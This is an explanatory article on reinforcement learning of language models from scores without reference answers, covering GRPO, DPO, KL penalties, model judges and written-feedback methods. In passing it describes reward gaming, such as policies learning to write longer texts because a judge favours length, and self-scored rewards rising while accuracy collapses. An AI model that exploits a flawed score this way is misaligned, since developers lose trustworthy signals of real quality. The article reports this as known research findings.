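# Training language models from a score when no reference answers exist

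## What it means to train on a score without reference answers

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers change how a model writes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. In supervised fine-tuning, they raise the model's probability of producing an example of good writing, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, some procedure scores it, and the update makes high-scoring texts more probable. When developers have no example text, they may have only a score to train on.

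Planning the next chapter of a novel is a task of this kind. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) gave a model a sketch of a whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what should happen next. The model had to reason about this material and write a detailed plan, which a second model would use to write the chapter. Their 30 books yielded 1,004 training examples, none of which contains a plan. Novelists don't publish their planning notes, so there are no plans to use as targets for ordinary fine-tuning.

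The model could learn to copy the chapters without planning them first. Gurung and Lapata tried this for comparison, and the fine-tuned model repeated itself heavily. They suspect it overfit, learning the particulars of a small set of chapters instead of how to write new ones, and they think a much larger dataset would have helped. But more chapters still wouldn't reveal much of the planning, because a finished chapter shows what the novelist decided but little about how. Gurung and Lapata instead had the model write plans and scored each one by how much it helped another model predict the real next chapter.

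The prompt is the text the model receives, here the material about the story. The policy is the model in training, viewed as assigning a probability to each plan it could write from that prompt. A reference answer is a stored example of what the policy has to write, here a plan. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, whether a person, a trained model, a program or a later event. The scalar reward is the single number the evaluator gives to one text.

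That single number covers the whole text. In older uses of reinforcement learning, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains with the example of a thermostat, a system acts over and over, and each action changes the situation it faces next. With a language model the usual set-up shrinks to one step: a prompt goes in, a complete text comes out, the evaluator returns a number, and the episode is over. Training tries to make the average number as high as possible:

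$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is a text that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes with its current weights $\theta$, and $R$ is the evaluator. No term in the formula represents an ideal text. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards one specific response, while a score separates better responses from worse ones, including those the model should avoid. Lambert draws this contrast for training on human preferences, but it applies more widely. The drawback is that a plan with one weak scene and a plan that is dull throughout can earn the same score of 0.5.

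A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed during the training run. Gurung and Lapata froze a copy of the starting policy and used it both to write the chapters and to measure how predictable the real ones were. If that copy had changed along with the policy, a rising score could have meant either that the plans were better or that the copy was scoring the same plans higher. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no document should be in its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gurung and Lapata chose only books published in 2024 or later because a model trained on a novel can plan its next chapter from memory.

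### Three situations behind one phrase

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward functions by their inputs. Some have the form $R(x,y,y^*)$ and compare the policy's text $y$ with a reference answer $y^*$, while others have the form $R(x,y)$ and use only the prompt $x$ and the text. This split leaves out a large class of evaluators that compute $R(x,y,m)$, where $m$ is some input other than a reference answer. In all three cases the policy gets a prompt and a number, never an example answer, but how useful the number is varies a good deal.

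For some tasks, such as describing the content of a network's activation in words, no good answer exists anywhere. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to turn an activation into a description and another to recover the activation from that text alone (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). The closer the recovered numbers are to the original, the higher the score. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method on layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B, with the negative mean squared error as the reward.

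Nobody has a correct description of an activation to check a generated one against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, therefore calls bad descriptions "implausible" rather than "false", because even an odd description might be true of the underlying computation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a supervised warm start, in which the policy learns to imitate explanations written by another language model. These are acceptable examples of what a description should look like, but they aren't guaranteed to be correct. Training then continues with the reconstruction score. The evaluator, which rebuilds the activation from the description, also keeps learning, so part of any rise in the score may come from the evaluator getting better at reading descriptions rather than from better descriptions.

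In mathematics, reference answers usually exist, but the policy does not receive them. A program extracts the final answer from the policy's text and compares it with the reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where rewards come from, still counts this as supervision of every task, even though the scoring is automatic, because each new problem needs a new reference answer.

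A model can be trained without reference answers even when the dataset contains them. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise news articles but ignored the human-written summaries that came with them. They argue that references for open-ended tasks are usually missing or of low quality. They also trained a comparison model whose reward was word overlap with the human-written summaries, and their own model's summaries won 99% of the head-to-head comparisons. Length may explain some of that margin, since the winning summaries were almost five times as long as the losing ones. But the result is consistent with a general criticism of references in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), which is that the same content has many good wordings and a reference captures only one of them.

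The novel fits neither of these situations, because the evaluator has the real next chapter but no reference plan. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement for research plans. A language model read thousands of published papers and extracted from each one a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements that a sound plan should meet. The policy receives only the goal, and a frozen copy of the starting policy grades its plan using the rubric. Carrying out the plan and looking at the results would be the ideal test, but Goel and colleagues consider that infeasible for most open-ended science. The rubric makes grading easier than planning, so the frozen copy can give useful grades to the policy as it trains. They also had a reference solution written for each goal, which helped them select training examples, but the policy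 never sees it.

Researchers differ on what counts as reference-free. Ito and colleagues use "context" for everything an evaluator consults apart from the text and a reference, including material the writing model never had, such as the later turns of a conversation. By their terms, a score that relies on a hidden rubric is reference-free. Yang and colleagues classify the next-chapter score as "reference-anchored" because it depends on a stored text. That label fits the evaluator but is less informative about the policy's position, since a chapter is not an example of a plan, and many different plans could have led to it.

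### Scores from outside and scores from the model itself

An activation, an answer key, a chapter and a rubric all provide information from outside the policy. Other methods instead compute the score from the policy's own behaviour.

Majority vote is the best-known method. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns 1, while the others earn 0. Suppose eight attempts at 17 × 24 give 408 five times, 398 twice and 418 once. The five answers of 408 earn 1, and 408 is correct, but if five attempts had given 418, they would have earned the same reward. The other common method rewards confidence. The reward is high when the policy assigned high probability to the tokens it wrote, or when its predictions at each step were concentrated on a few candidates.

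He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where such rewards lead. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives to the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy near its current state. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

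With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 40% moves to 64% after one such round and to 83% after two. Real updates go only part of the way, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its share, the share tends to 100%. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. The effect, which He and colleagues call sharpening, raises the probability of answers the policy already tended to give.

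Their experiments support this, at least for a small model on mathematics problems. Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, this collapse came after about 1,000 steps. They also examined 25 problems individually, using confidence as the reward. Training changed the model's preferred answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only three cases, and in the other 22 it strengthened the preference the model already had.

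Internal signals can still be useful. He et al. found that training on problems the model was getting wrong could still correct its answers to two problems it had not trained on, and that the collapse did not happen on small datasets. Sharpening helps when a model's confidence already correlates with correctness. But the signal doesn't reveal whether it does, and *DE-Venus* (2026) warns that an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors.

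The case for using voting or confidence as the score is even weaker for open-ended writing. Voting requires answers that can match, and two chapter plans won't match unless another procedure groups them by meaning. Confidence can be computed for any text, but the plan a model assigns the highest probability is likely to be the most conventional one, and it is doubtful that training for fiction should reward that.

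A model that grades its own writing is harder to classify. Ou and colleagues have one model write several responses to a prompt, compare them in pairs and reward each response according to how many comparisons it wins. The model's judgement of a finished text is a more informative signal than its confidence while writing, and a few dozen training steps produced clear gains on a standard test of general instructions. But the method adds no information from outside the model, and the model will probably miss the same flaws when judging as it does when writing. Goel and colleagues also have a model grade texts from its own lineage, but they give the grader a rubric drawn from a published paper. Whether the score depends on anything the policy did not already contain therefore matters more than which model computes it.

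### Why people want it, what can go wrong, and where scores come from

Training on a score could extend reinforcement learning to the many tasks for which reference answers are too expensive to write, or for which no expert could write them reliably. One danger is that the score poorly measures the quality people care about, so it rises while the texts get no better. Another is that the gain comes from recalling relevant material the model was trained on before its cutoff. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists such contamination among the known sources of apparent progress in training without labels.

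External evaluators for tasks without reference answers fall into three groups. The first group reads the text and grades it: people, models trained to predict people's preferences, or language models given instructions and perhaps a rubric. The second measures what another model can do with the text, such as predict a chapter or rebuild an activation, regardless of how the text reads. The third scores the text against later events, as when an election forecast is scored after the votes are counted.

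## How one number per text changes the model

Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average score of the texts the policy writes. For a single prompt $x$, that average is a sum over every text the policy could write, with each score weighted by the text's probability:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

To raise the sum, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases it fastest. If the evaluator is frozen, a given text keeps the same score whatever the policy's weights are, so only the probabilities change:

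$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because there are far too many possible texts. The log-derivative trick, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, count among the field's foundational tools, turns the sum into an average that a few samples can estimate. The derivative of $\log\pi$ is $\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and therefore

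$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The policy gradient changes the weights to make the tokens of each sampled text more probable, in proportion to the text's score. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same $\nabla\log\pi$, but on a text from another source and with a fixed multiplier of 1 instead of a score.

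The score is used only as a multiplier. Training doesn't require knowing how the score would change if the text changed slightly, so the evaluator need not be differentiable. The score can be a person's mark out of ten, the output of a program or the result of an election. However, the policy learns only from texts it happens to write, and a score of 0.3 doesn't indicate how to write a text that would have earned 0.6.

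### Comparing texts written for one prompt

If every score lies between 0 and 1, training raises the probability of each sampled text, good or bad. Good texts gain on bad ones only because their increases are larger, and with few samples the result depends heavily on which texts the policy happened to write. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the score. As Lambert explains, this leaves the average update unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$, but makes individual updates much less erratic. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, which is positive for texts that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse.

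An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ texts for the same prompt, uses their mean score $\bar r$ as the baseline and divides by their standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)+\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

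If four chapter plans score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.218, so the advantages are about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. The update makes the best plan's tokens more probable and the other plans' tokens less probable, with a strong effect on the worst plan and a slight one on the two in the middle. The plans that scored 0.4 have negative advantages because they fall below this group's mean. If the other three plans had all scored 0.2, a plan with 0.4 would have had an advantage of 1.73.

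If all four plans get the same score, whether 0.4 or 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Such ties are common when the score is pass or fail. If the policy passes with probability $p$, all the scores in a group of $G$ texts are equal with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$ (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*). With a 5% pass rate and eight texts per group, about two thirds of the groups provide no training signal.

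### Keeping the updates under control

The full GRPO objective puts the advantage inside two safeguards:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{avg}_{i}\;\mathrm{avg}_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=p^{\text{now}}_{i,t}\,/\,p^{\text{then}}_{i,t}$$

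Here $\mathrm{avg}_{t}$ is the average over the tokens of text $i$, and $\mathrm{avg}_{i}$ is the average over the $G$ texts in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares $p^{\text{now}}_{i,t}$, the current probability of token $t$ in text $i$, with $p^{\text{then}}_{i,t}$, its probability when the policy generated the text. Training often reuses a batch of texts for several gradient steps (one to four is common, according to Lambert). After the first step, the current policy differs from the one that generated the texts, and the ratio corrects for this difference. It starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as the weights change.

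Clipping limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved 20% in the intended direction, for example from 0.10 to 0.12 in a good text or from 0.10 to 0.08 in a bad one. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum in the formula keeps the gradient active, so training can still correct the mistake. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that the limit is needed because large updates could derail training.

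Clipping starts afresh with each batch, so over thousands of batches the policy can still drift a long way. The KL penalty limits this total drift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

is large when the policy often writes texts that the frozen starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ finds improbable. The exact value is another sum over all possible texts, so in practice training estimates it from the sampled tokens, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) does.

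The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between score and drift. If training maximised the plain average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, the best possible policy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.2$, the probability of a plan that scores 0.8 would grow by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4, relative to that of a plan that scores 0.4. The sharpening formula of He and colleagues is a case of the same rule, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other answer. GRPO's rescaled advantages change the exact optimum, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards its starting point.

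The quantum field theory runs keep the clipping but omit the KL penalty, and Lambert reports that many developers training on checkable answers have also turned the penalty off. It is less necessary when a program can check the answer exactly. A fallible evaluator may score texts unreliably when they are unlike those the starting model writes, and the penalty keeps the policy away from such texts.

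### Noise and scale

A judge might give the same plan 0.5 on one reading and 0.6 on another. Each score is $r_i=q_i+e_i$, where $q_i$ is the plan's quality and $e_i$ is the judge's error. The advantage then contains both $q_i-\bar q$ and $e_i-\bar e$, and both affect the update in the same way. An error that is the same for every text in the group cancels, so it does no harm if a judge is too generous to all the plans for one prompt by the same amount. Random errors add noise that averages out over many groups, though this takes more samples. But if a judge favors long texts, its errors go in the same direction in group after group, and the policy learns to write longer texts even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

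Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify random errors. If four equally good plans score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 because the judge is slightly inconsistent, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These are about as large as the advantages in the earlier example, where the scores differed by as much as 0.6. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division. But dropping it also reduces the advantage of a rare success, which may be the most useful text in the batch. A group with one success in eight has a small spread, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it.

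The division also gives prompts with different scoring ranges similar influence on training. If scores run from 0 to 1 on one prompt and from 0 to 1,000 on another, the raw differences would let the second prompt dominate, but the rescaled advantages are of similar size. But the division can't correct the same imbalance within a score that averages parts with different ranges. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*. They trained models to write programs for optimisation contests in which the best solution is unknown, and they ran each program on ten hidden test cases. Suppose program A scores 5,000 on one case and 20 on another, while program B scores 4,900 and 80. A has the higher average, although B scores only 2% less on the first case and four times as much on the second.

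They also found that common solutions can outweigh rare ones. Among 16 programs, for example, one might score 1.0, ten variants of a familiar approach 0.7 each, and five failures 0. The mean is then 0.5. The best program is 0.5 above the mean, while the ten familiar ones are each 0.2 above it, or 2.0 in total. The update therefore puts four times as much weight on the familiar approach as on the best one.

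To fix this, Lin and colleagues rank the programs separately on each test case. The best program gets 1, invalid programs get −1 and the rest get between −0.5 and 0.5. The average over test cases is the advantage. Training on only 12 contest tasks raised Qwen3-8B's rating on similar contests from 845 to 903 with raw scores and to 987 with ranks. On USACO, a set of programming problems with exact solutions, raw scores barely changed its result (40.4% before, 40.2% after), while their method raised it to 43.3%. Ranking alone did not produce this gain. Evenly spaced rewards for each rank gave a contest rating of 960 but only 39.7% on USACO. The benefit over raw scores was less clear for a second model, GLM-Z1-9B. On one of the exact-solution tests, raw scores raised its result from 49.2% to 53.3%, close to the 54.7% with ranks.

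### Keeping the best text, or making pairs

One simpler way to use a score is to sample several texts, keep the one that scores highest and fine-tune the model on it. This is called rejection sampling or rejection fine-tuning. Of the four plans, only the one that scored 0.8 becomes a training example. The method needs no ratio, clipping or common scale because it only has to find the highest-scoring text. But when scores are noisy, picking the highest favours texts whose scores were too high by luck.

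Rejection fine-tuning also learns nothing directly from failures. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares it with GRPO, using the same prompts, group size and KL penalty for both. Rejection fine-tuning differs in that it discards failed attempts, whose probability GRPO lowers, and updates the model by ordinary supervised learning. Song and colleagues show that, in their setting, rejection fine-tuning amounts to a policy gradient with a score of 0 or 1 and no baseline. It did worse than their methods with baselines on logic puzzles and mathematics problems.

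Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence on open-ended tasks in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They had a model revise its failed responses, then compared two ways of training on the good revisions. Adding the revisions to the sampled groups and applying a GRPO-style update did 37% better on average across general chat and writing benchmarks than fine-tuning the model to imitate them. The policy learned more from comparing a good revision with the failures around it than from the revision alone.

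Scores can also become preference pairs. The four plans yield five pairs with a winner $y^w$ and a loser $y^l$, since the two plans at 0.4 tie. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy favours the winner more strongly than the starting model did. Failures now count, and the scale of the scores no longer matters. The size of the gap is lost, though: 0.8 against 0.2 is one win, and so is 0.4 against 0.2. DPO usually works from a fixed collection of pairs, which makes it cheap to run, but as training goes on the policy may be learning from texts it would no longer write.

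### Which sentence was good, and why

All of these methods give one score to a whole text. In GRPO, every token of a text gets the same advantage, so if a plan scores 0.8 because of a strong final scene, the update also reinforces its dull opening. Training on many samples partly corrects this, because strong final scenes appear more often in high-scoring plans and dull openings don't. But the correction is slow, especially for longer texts, which have more parts that could explain the score. Working out which part of a text led to its score is the problem of credit assignment.

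*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write small interactive web applications. A judge model scores each application against a rubric and identifies the lines of code that probably caused each fault. If the application has a negative advantage, those lines count three times as much in the update and related code counts one and a half times as much. If the advantage is positive, those lines keep their normal weight and the rest of the code counts slightly more.

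Before reinforcement learning, the model passed 26.85% of the tests on a benchmark of such applications. Training with an all-or-nothing score left it at 27.00%, a graded score raised it to 33.00%, and the graded score with located faults raised it to 41.25%. In another variant, Jin and colleagues penalized faulty lines even in applications that had done better than the rest of their group, and this reached only 37.00%. Locating faults therefore helped, but it worked better for dividing an application's group-based score among its lines than for penalizing lines regardless of that score. The method would be harder to apply to prose, because a flat chapter may have no single sentence at fault, whereas a broken button often traces back to a particular function.

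A score also leaves out the reasons behind it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, imagine a judge who calls one response redundant but correct and another compact but full of typos. Both might get 0.8, although they need opposite corrections. Language models used as judges often write out such reasons before giving a score, but ordinary training discards them.

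### Training on written feedback

Luo and colleagues drop the score altogether. They collect responses along with written comments on them, then fine-tune the model to produce each response from the prompt and its comment $c$. The model approximates

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y),$$

which favours responses likely to attract the comment $c$. When the model is in use, the prompt includes the kind of comment the user would like to be able to make, such as that the code is correct and efficient. In a later stage, the model writes under favourable comments, receives new ones and trains on those. In pilot experiments this matched or beat both rejection fine-tuning and GRPO. Every response can serve as training material, including bad ones, because the comment attached to it identifies its faults.

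Song and colleagues keep the score and add a critique. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, writes a first attempt, a much larger model criticises it, and the small model tries again. Users won't supply a critique before the model's first answer, so the aim is to improve first attempts. One method, self-distillation, trains the small model to produce the improved second attempt from the original prompt alone. Another, feedback modelling, trains it to predict the critique as an extra task.

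Critiques didn't help much when they were only part of the conversation. On logic puzzles, GRPO over both attempts got 35% of first attempts correct, about the same as GRPO on single attempts (37%). Self-distillation reached 80% and feedback modelling 88%. The content of the critiques also mattered, since self-distillation did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced them with a statement of only whether the answer was correct.

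On short stories from the LitBench dataset, which a model judge scored from 1 to 10, GRPO on scores alone raised the average from 4.20 to 6.83, and self-distillation raised it to 8.80. The same models improved less on WritingBench, which covers kinds of writing they weren't trained on, reaching 5.92 with scores alone and 6.71 with self-distillation. A comparison method that uses feedback to improve the text directly, without changing the weights, reached 8.25 on LitBench but only 5.30 on WritingBench. Much of the gain on the stories may therefore come from task-specific information in the critiques.

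Huang and colleagues use critiques partly to get a training signal from groups of responses whose scores provide none. They trained on 7,500 requests from real conversations, and a response scored 1 if a judge preferred it to one by GPT-4o and 0 otherwise. The judge therefore had a reference answer that the policy lacked. For each request, the policy read its failed responses together with the judge's critiques and wrote revisions. The judge scored these too, so training improved the policy's revising as well as its first answers. When every response in a group had failed, a successful revision replaced one of the failures, so the group again contained different scores to compare.

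| Experiment | Measure | Before training | Best score-only run | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | LitBench stories (1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 |
| Song and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | WritingBench (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six measures | 24.30 | 40.11 | 50.19 |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Creative writing (0–100) | 53.96 | 68.12 | 66.21 |
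| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average of six measures | 53.95 | 67.08 | 69.26 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Creative writing (0–100) | 63.27 | 69.56 | 70.78 |

More than half of Llama's ten-point gain comes from one of the six measures, a win rate adjusted for length. On creative writing, the measure closest to planning a novel, Llama did better with a rubric-based score and no written feedback. Qwen3-8B started much stronger and gained only about two points on average. Huang and colleagues also report that their method matched the final results of a score-only run in less than half the training steps, though its steps include the extra work of writing and scoring revisions.

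The difference between the two models is consistent with the arithmetic of group scores. A scalar is enough when the policy already writes some good texts and some bad ones for most prompts, and when enough samples can be scored for errors in credit to average out. If only one text in a hundred succeeds, Song and colleagues' analysis implies that reliably estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of a hundred samples. A critique of a failed text can then supply a direction for improvement that the score doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that adding revisions only where scores were low worked better than adding them to every group.

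In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for experiments in alignment research. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for a human expert and gives each plan a detailed report and a score. Training directly on that score is the upper benchmark for the other methods, so a single number loses little that matters when an expert can grade every text. A human expert would have to make far too many judgements for this, so the experiment instead uses fewer written reports to improve a cheaper evaluator.

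## Scores from human preferences, model judges and rubrics

Two readers may give the same chapter plan a 5 and an 8 out of ten, yet agree that it is better than another plan. The older method of turning human judgement into a score therefore starts from comparisons. People read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a text and returns a number, to predict those choices. The Bradley-Terry formula links the numbers to the choices:

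$$P(y^w\text{ beats }y^l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model $r$ gives one summary 2.0 and another 0.9, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 75% of the time. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l))$ over all the comparisons. The model's weights barely change for a choice it already predicts with high probability, and change more as that probability falls. The predictions and the advantages within a group depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

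Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started from a model fine-tuned on summaries written by the posters. Hired labellers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. They then used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty to keep it near the fine-tuned model. The scores did not depend on how closely the policy's summaries matched the posters' own.

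Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating the human summaries, the figure was 43%. A larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, was still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Training on a score can therefore make a model's summaries better than the references it started from. These references were fairly easy to beat, since labellers gave only 23% of them the top mark for overall quality, compared with 45% of the larger policy's summaries.

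On news articles, which it had not trained on, the reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### Language models as judges

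Labellers spent thousands of hours making the comparisons, and a new kind of writing might need new ones. A model judge uses written instructions instead of these comparisons. It can grade each text, compare texts in pairs or answer yes-or-no questions about them.

Grading takes the least compute, but whole-number grades often produce ties. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have judges grade from 0 to 9 and average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the text scores 7.4. If it puts 80% on a 7 and 20% on an 8, the text scores 7.2.

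Comparing texts is often easier for a judge than grading them separately, as it is for people, but it takes more judgements. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues count 8 judgements to grade eight texts separately. Comparing every pair takes 56, because each pair is judged in both orders to counter judges' tendency to favour a text for its position in the prompt. Comparing one randomly chosen text with each of the other seven, again in both orders, takes 14.

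Ou and colleagues, whose model judges its own responses, also swap the order in half of the comparisons. They count only pairs whose lengths are within about 20% of each other, and give a shorter winner a higher score. Their method raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, from 52.4% to 59.9%. The benefit was less clear on stories, where their model won 55% of comparisons against a method in which the model grades its outputs one at a time, but only 50.5% against a simpler method that also uses the model's own pairwise choices.

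Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask general questions that apply to a whole dataset, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log-probability that the evaluator answers "Yes". With several questions or several evaluators it becomes a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i,q} a_i\,b_q\,\log P_{iq}$$

Here $P_{iq}$ is the probability that evaluator $i$ gives the wanted answer to question $q$, and the developers choose the weights $a_i$ for the evaluators and $b_q$ for the questions. Because the terms are logarithms, a single low probability lowers the score sharply. With equal weights, a text with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8 on two questions scores −0.45, while one with 0.99 and 0.3 scores −1.21.

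They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the policy acting as its own evaluator. The policy's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a run scored against the true answers. However, accuracy collapsed when they trained for much longer. The result supports the method for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. It is weaker evidence for chapter plans, since a model that can spot a mistake in a sum may not recognise a dull plot.

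Another experiment is closer to open-ended writing because it targets a quality that an answer key doesn't capture. Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy to answer questions about a passage. One question they asked the evaluator was whether the passage supported the answer, even if the answer seemed factually wrong. They added the resulting reward to one for matching the reference answer. On FaithEval, a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, accuracy was 28.2% before training, 61.8% with the matching reward alone and 70.4% with both. But average accuracy on the kinds of questions used in training was lower with both rewards (57.0%) than with matching alone (62.1%).

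### Training the judge

A developer can also train the judge. Whitehouse and colleagues, whose work also appears in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), call a judge trained this way a language model as reward model. Unlike reward models fitted to human comparisons, it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The researchers sampled answers to difficult mathematics problems from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they wanted to improve, and had a stronger model label each answer as correct or incorrect. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to reproduce these labels. Finally, they used its verdicts to train the policy on 3,000 problems without reference answers.

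| Evaluator for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself, prompted as a judge | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted as a judge | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted as a judge | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% |

The 1.7B judge was right about only 57% of answers in a validation set, little better than guessing, but it still improved the policy by more than three points. Its random errors presumably averaged out over many samples. Training this judge raised its accuracy by only a quarter of a point and did not improve the policy further. Training the 32B judge raised its accuracy from 70% to 81%.

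The advantage over conventional reward models was smaller on open-ended requests, for which Whitehouse and colleagues had the 1.7B model compare its own responses in pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% using the best conventional reward model. On creative writing, the judge raised the win rate from 6.9% to 14.7% and one conventional reward model raised it to 15.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Other language models chose the winners in these tests, so the results measure agreement among models more directly than they measure human preferences.

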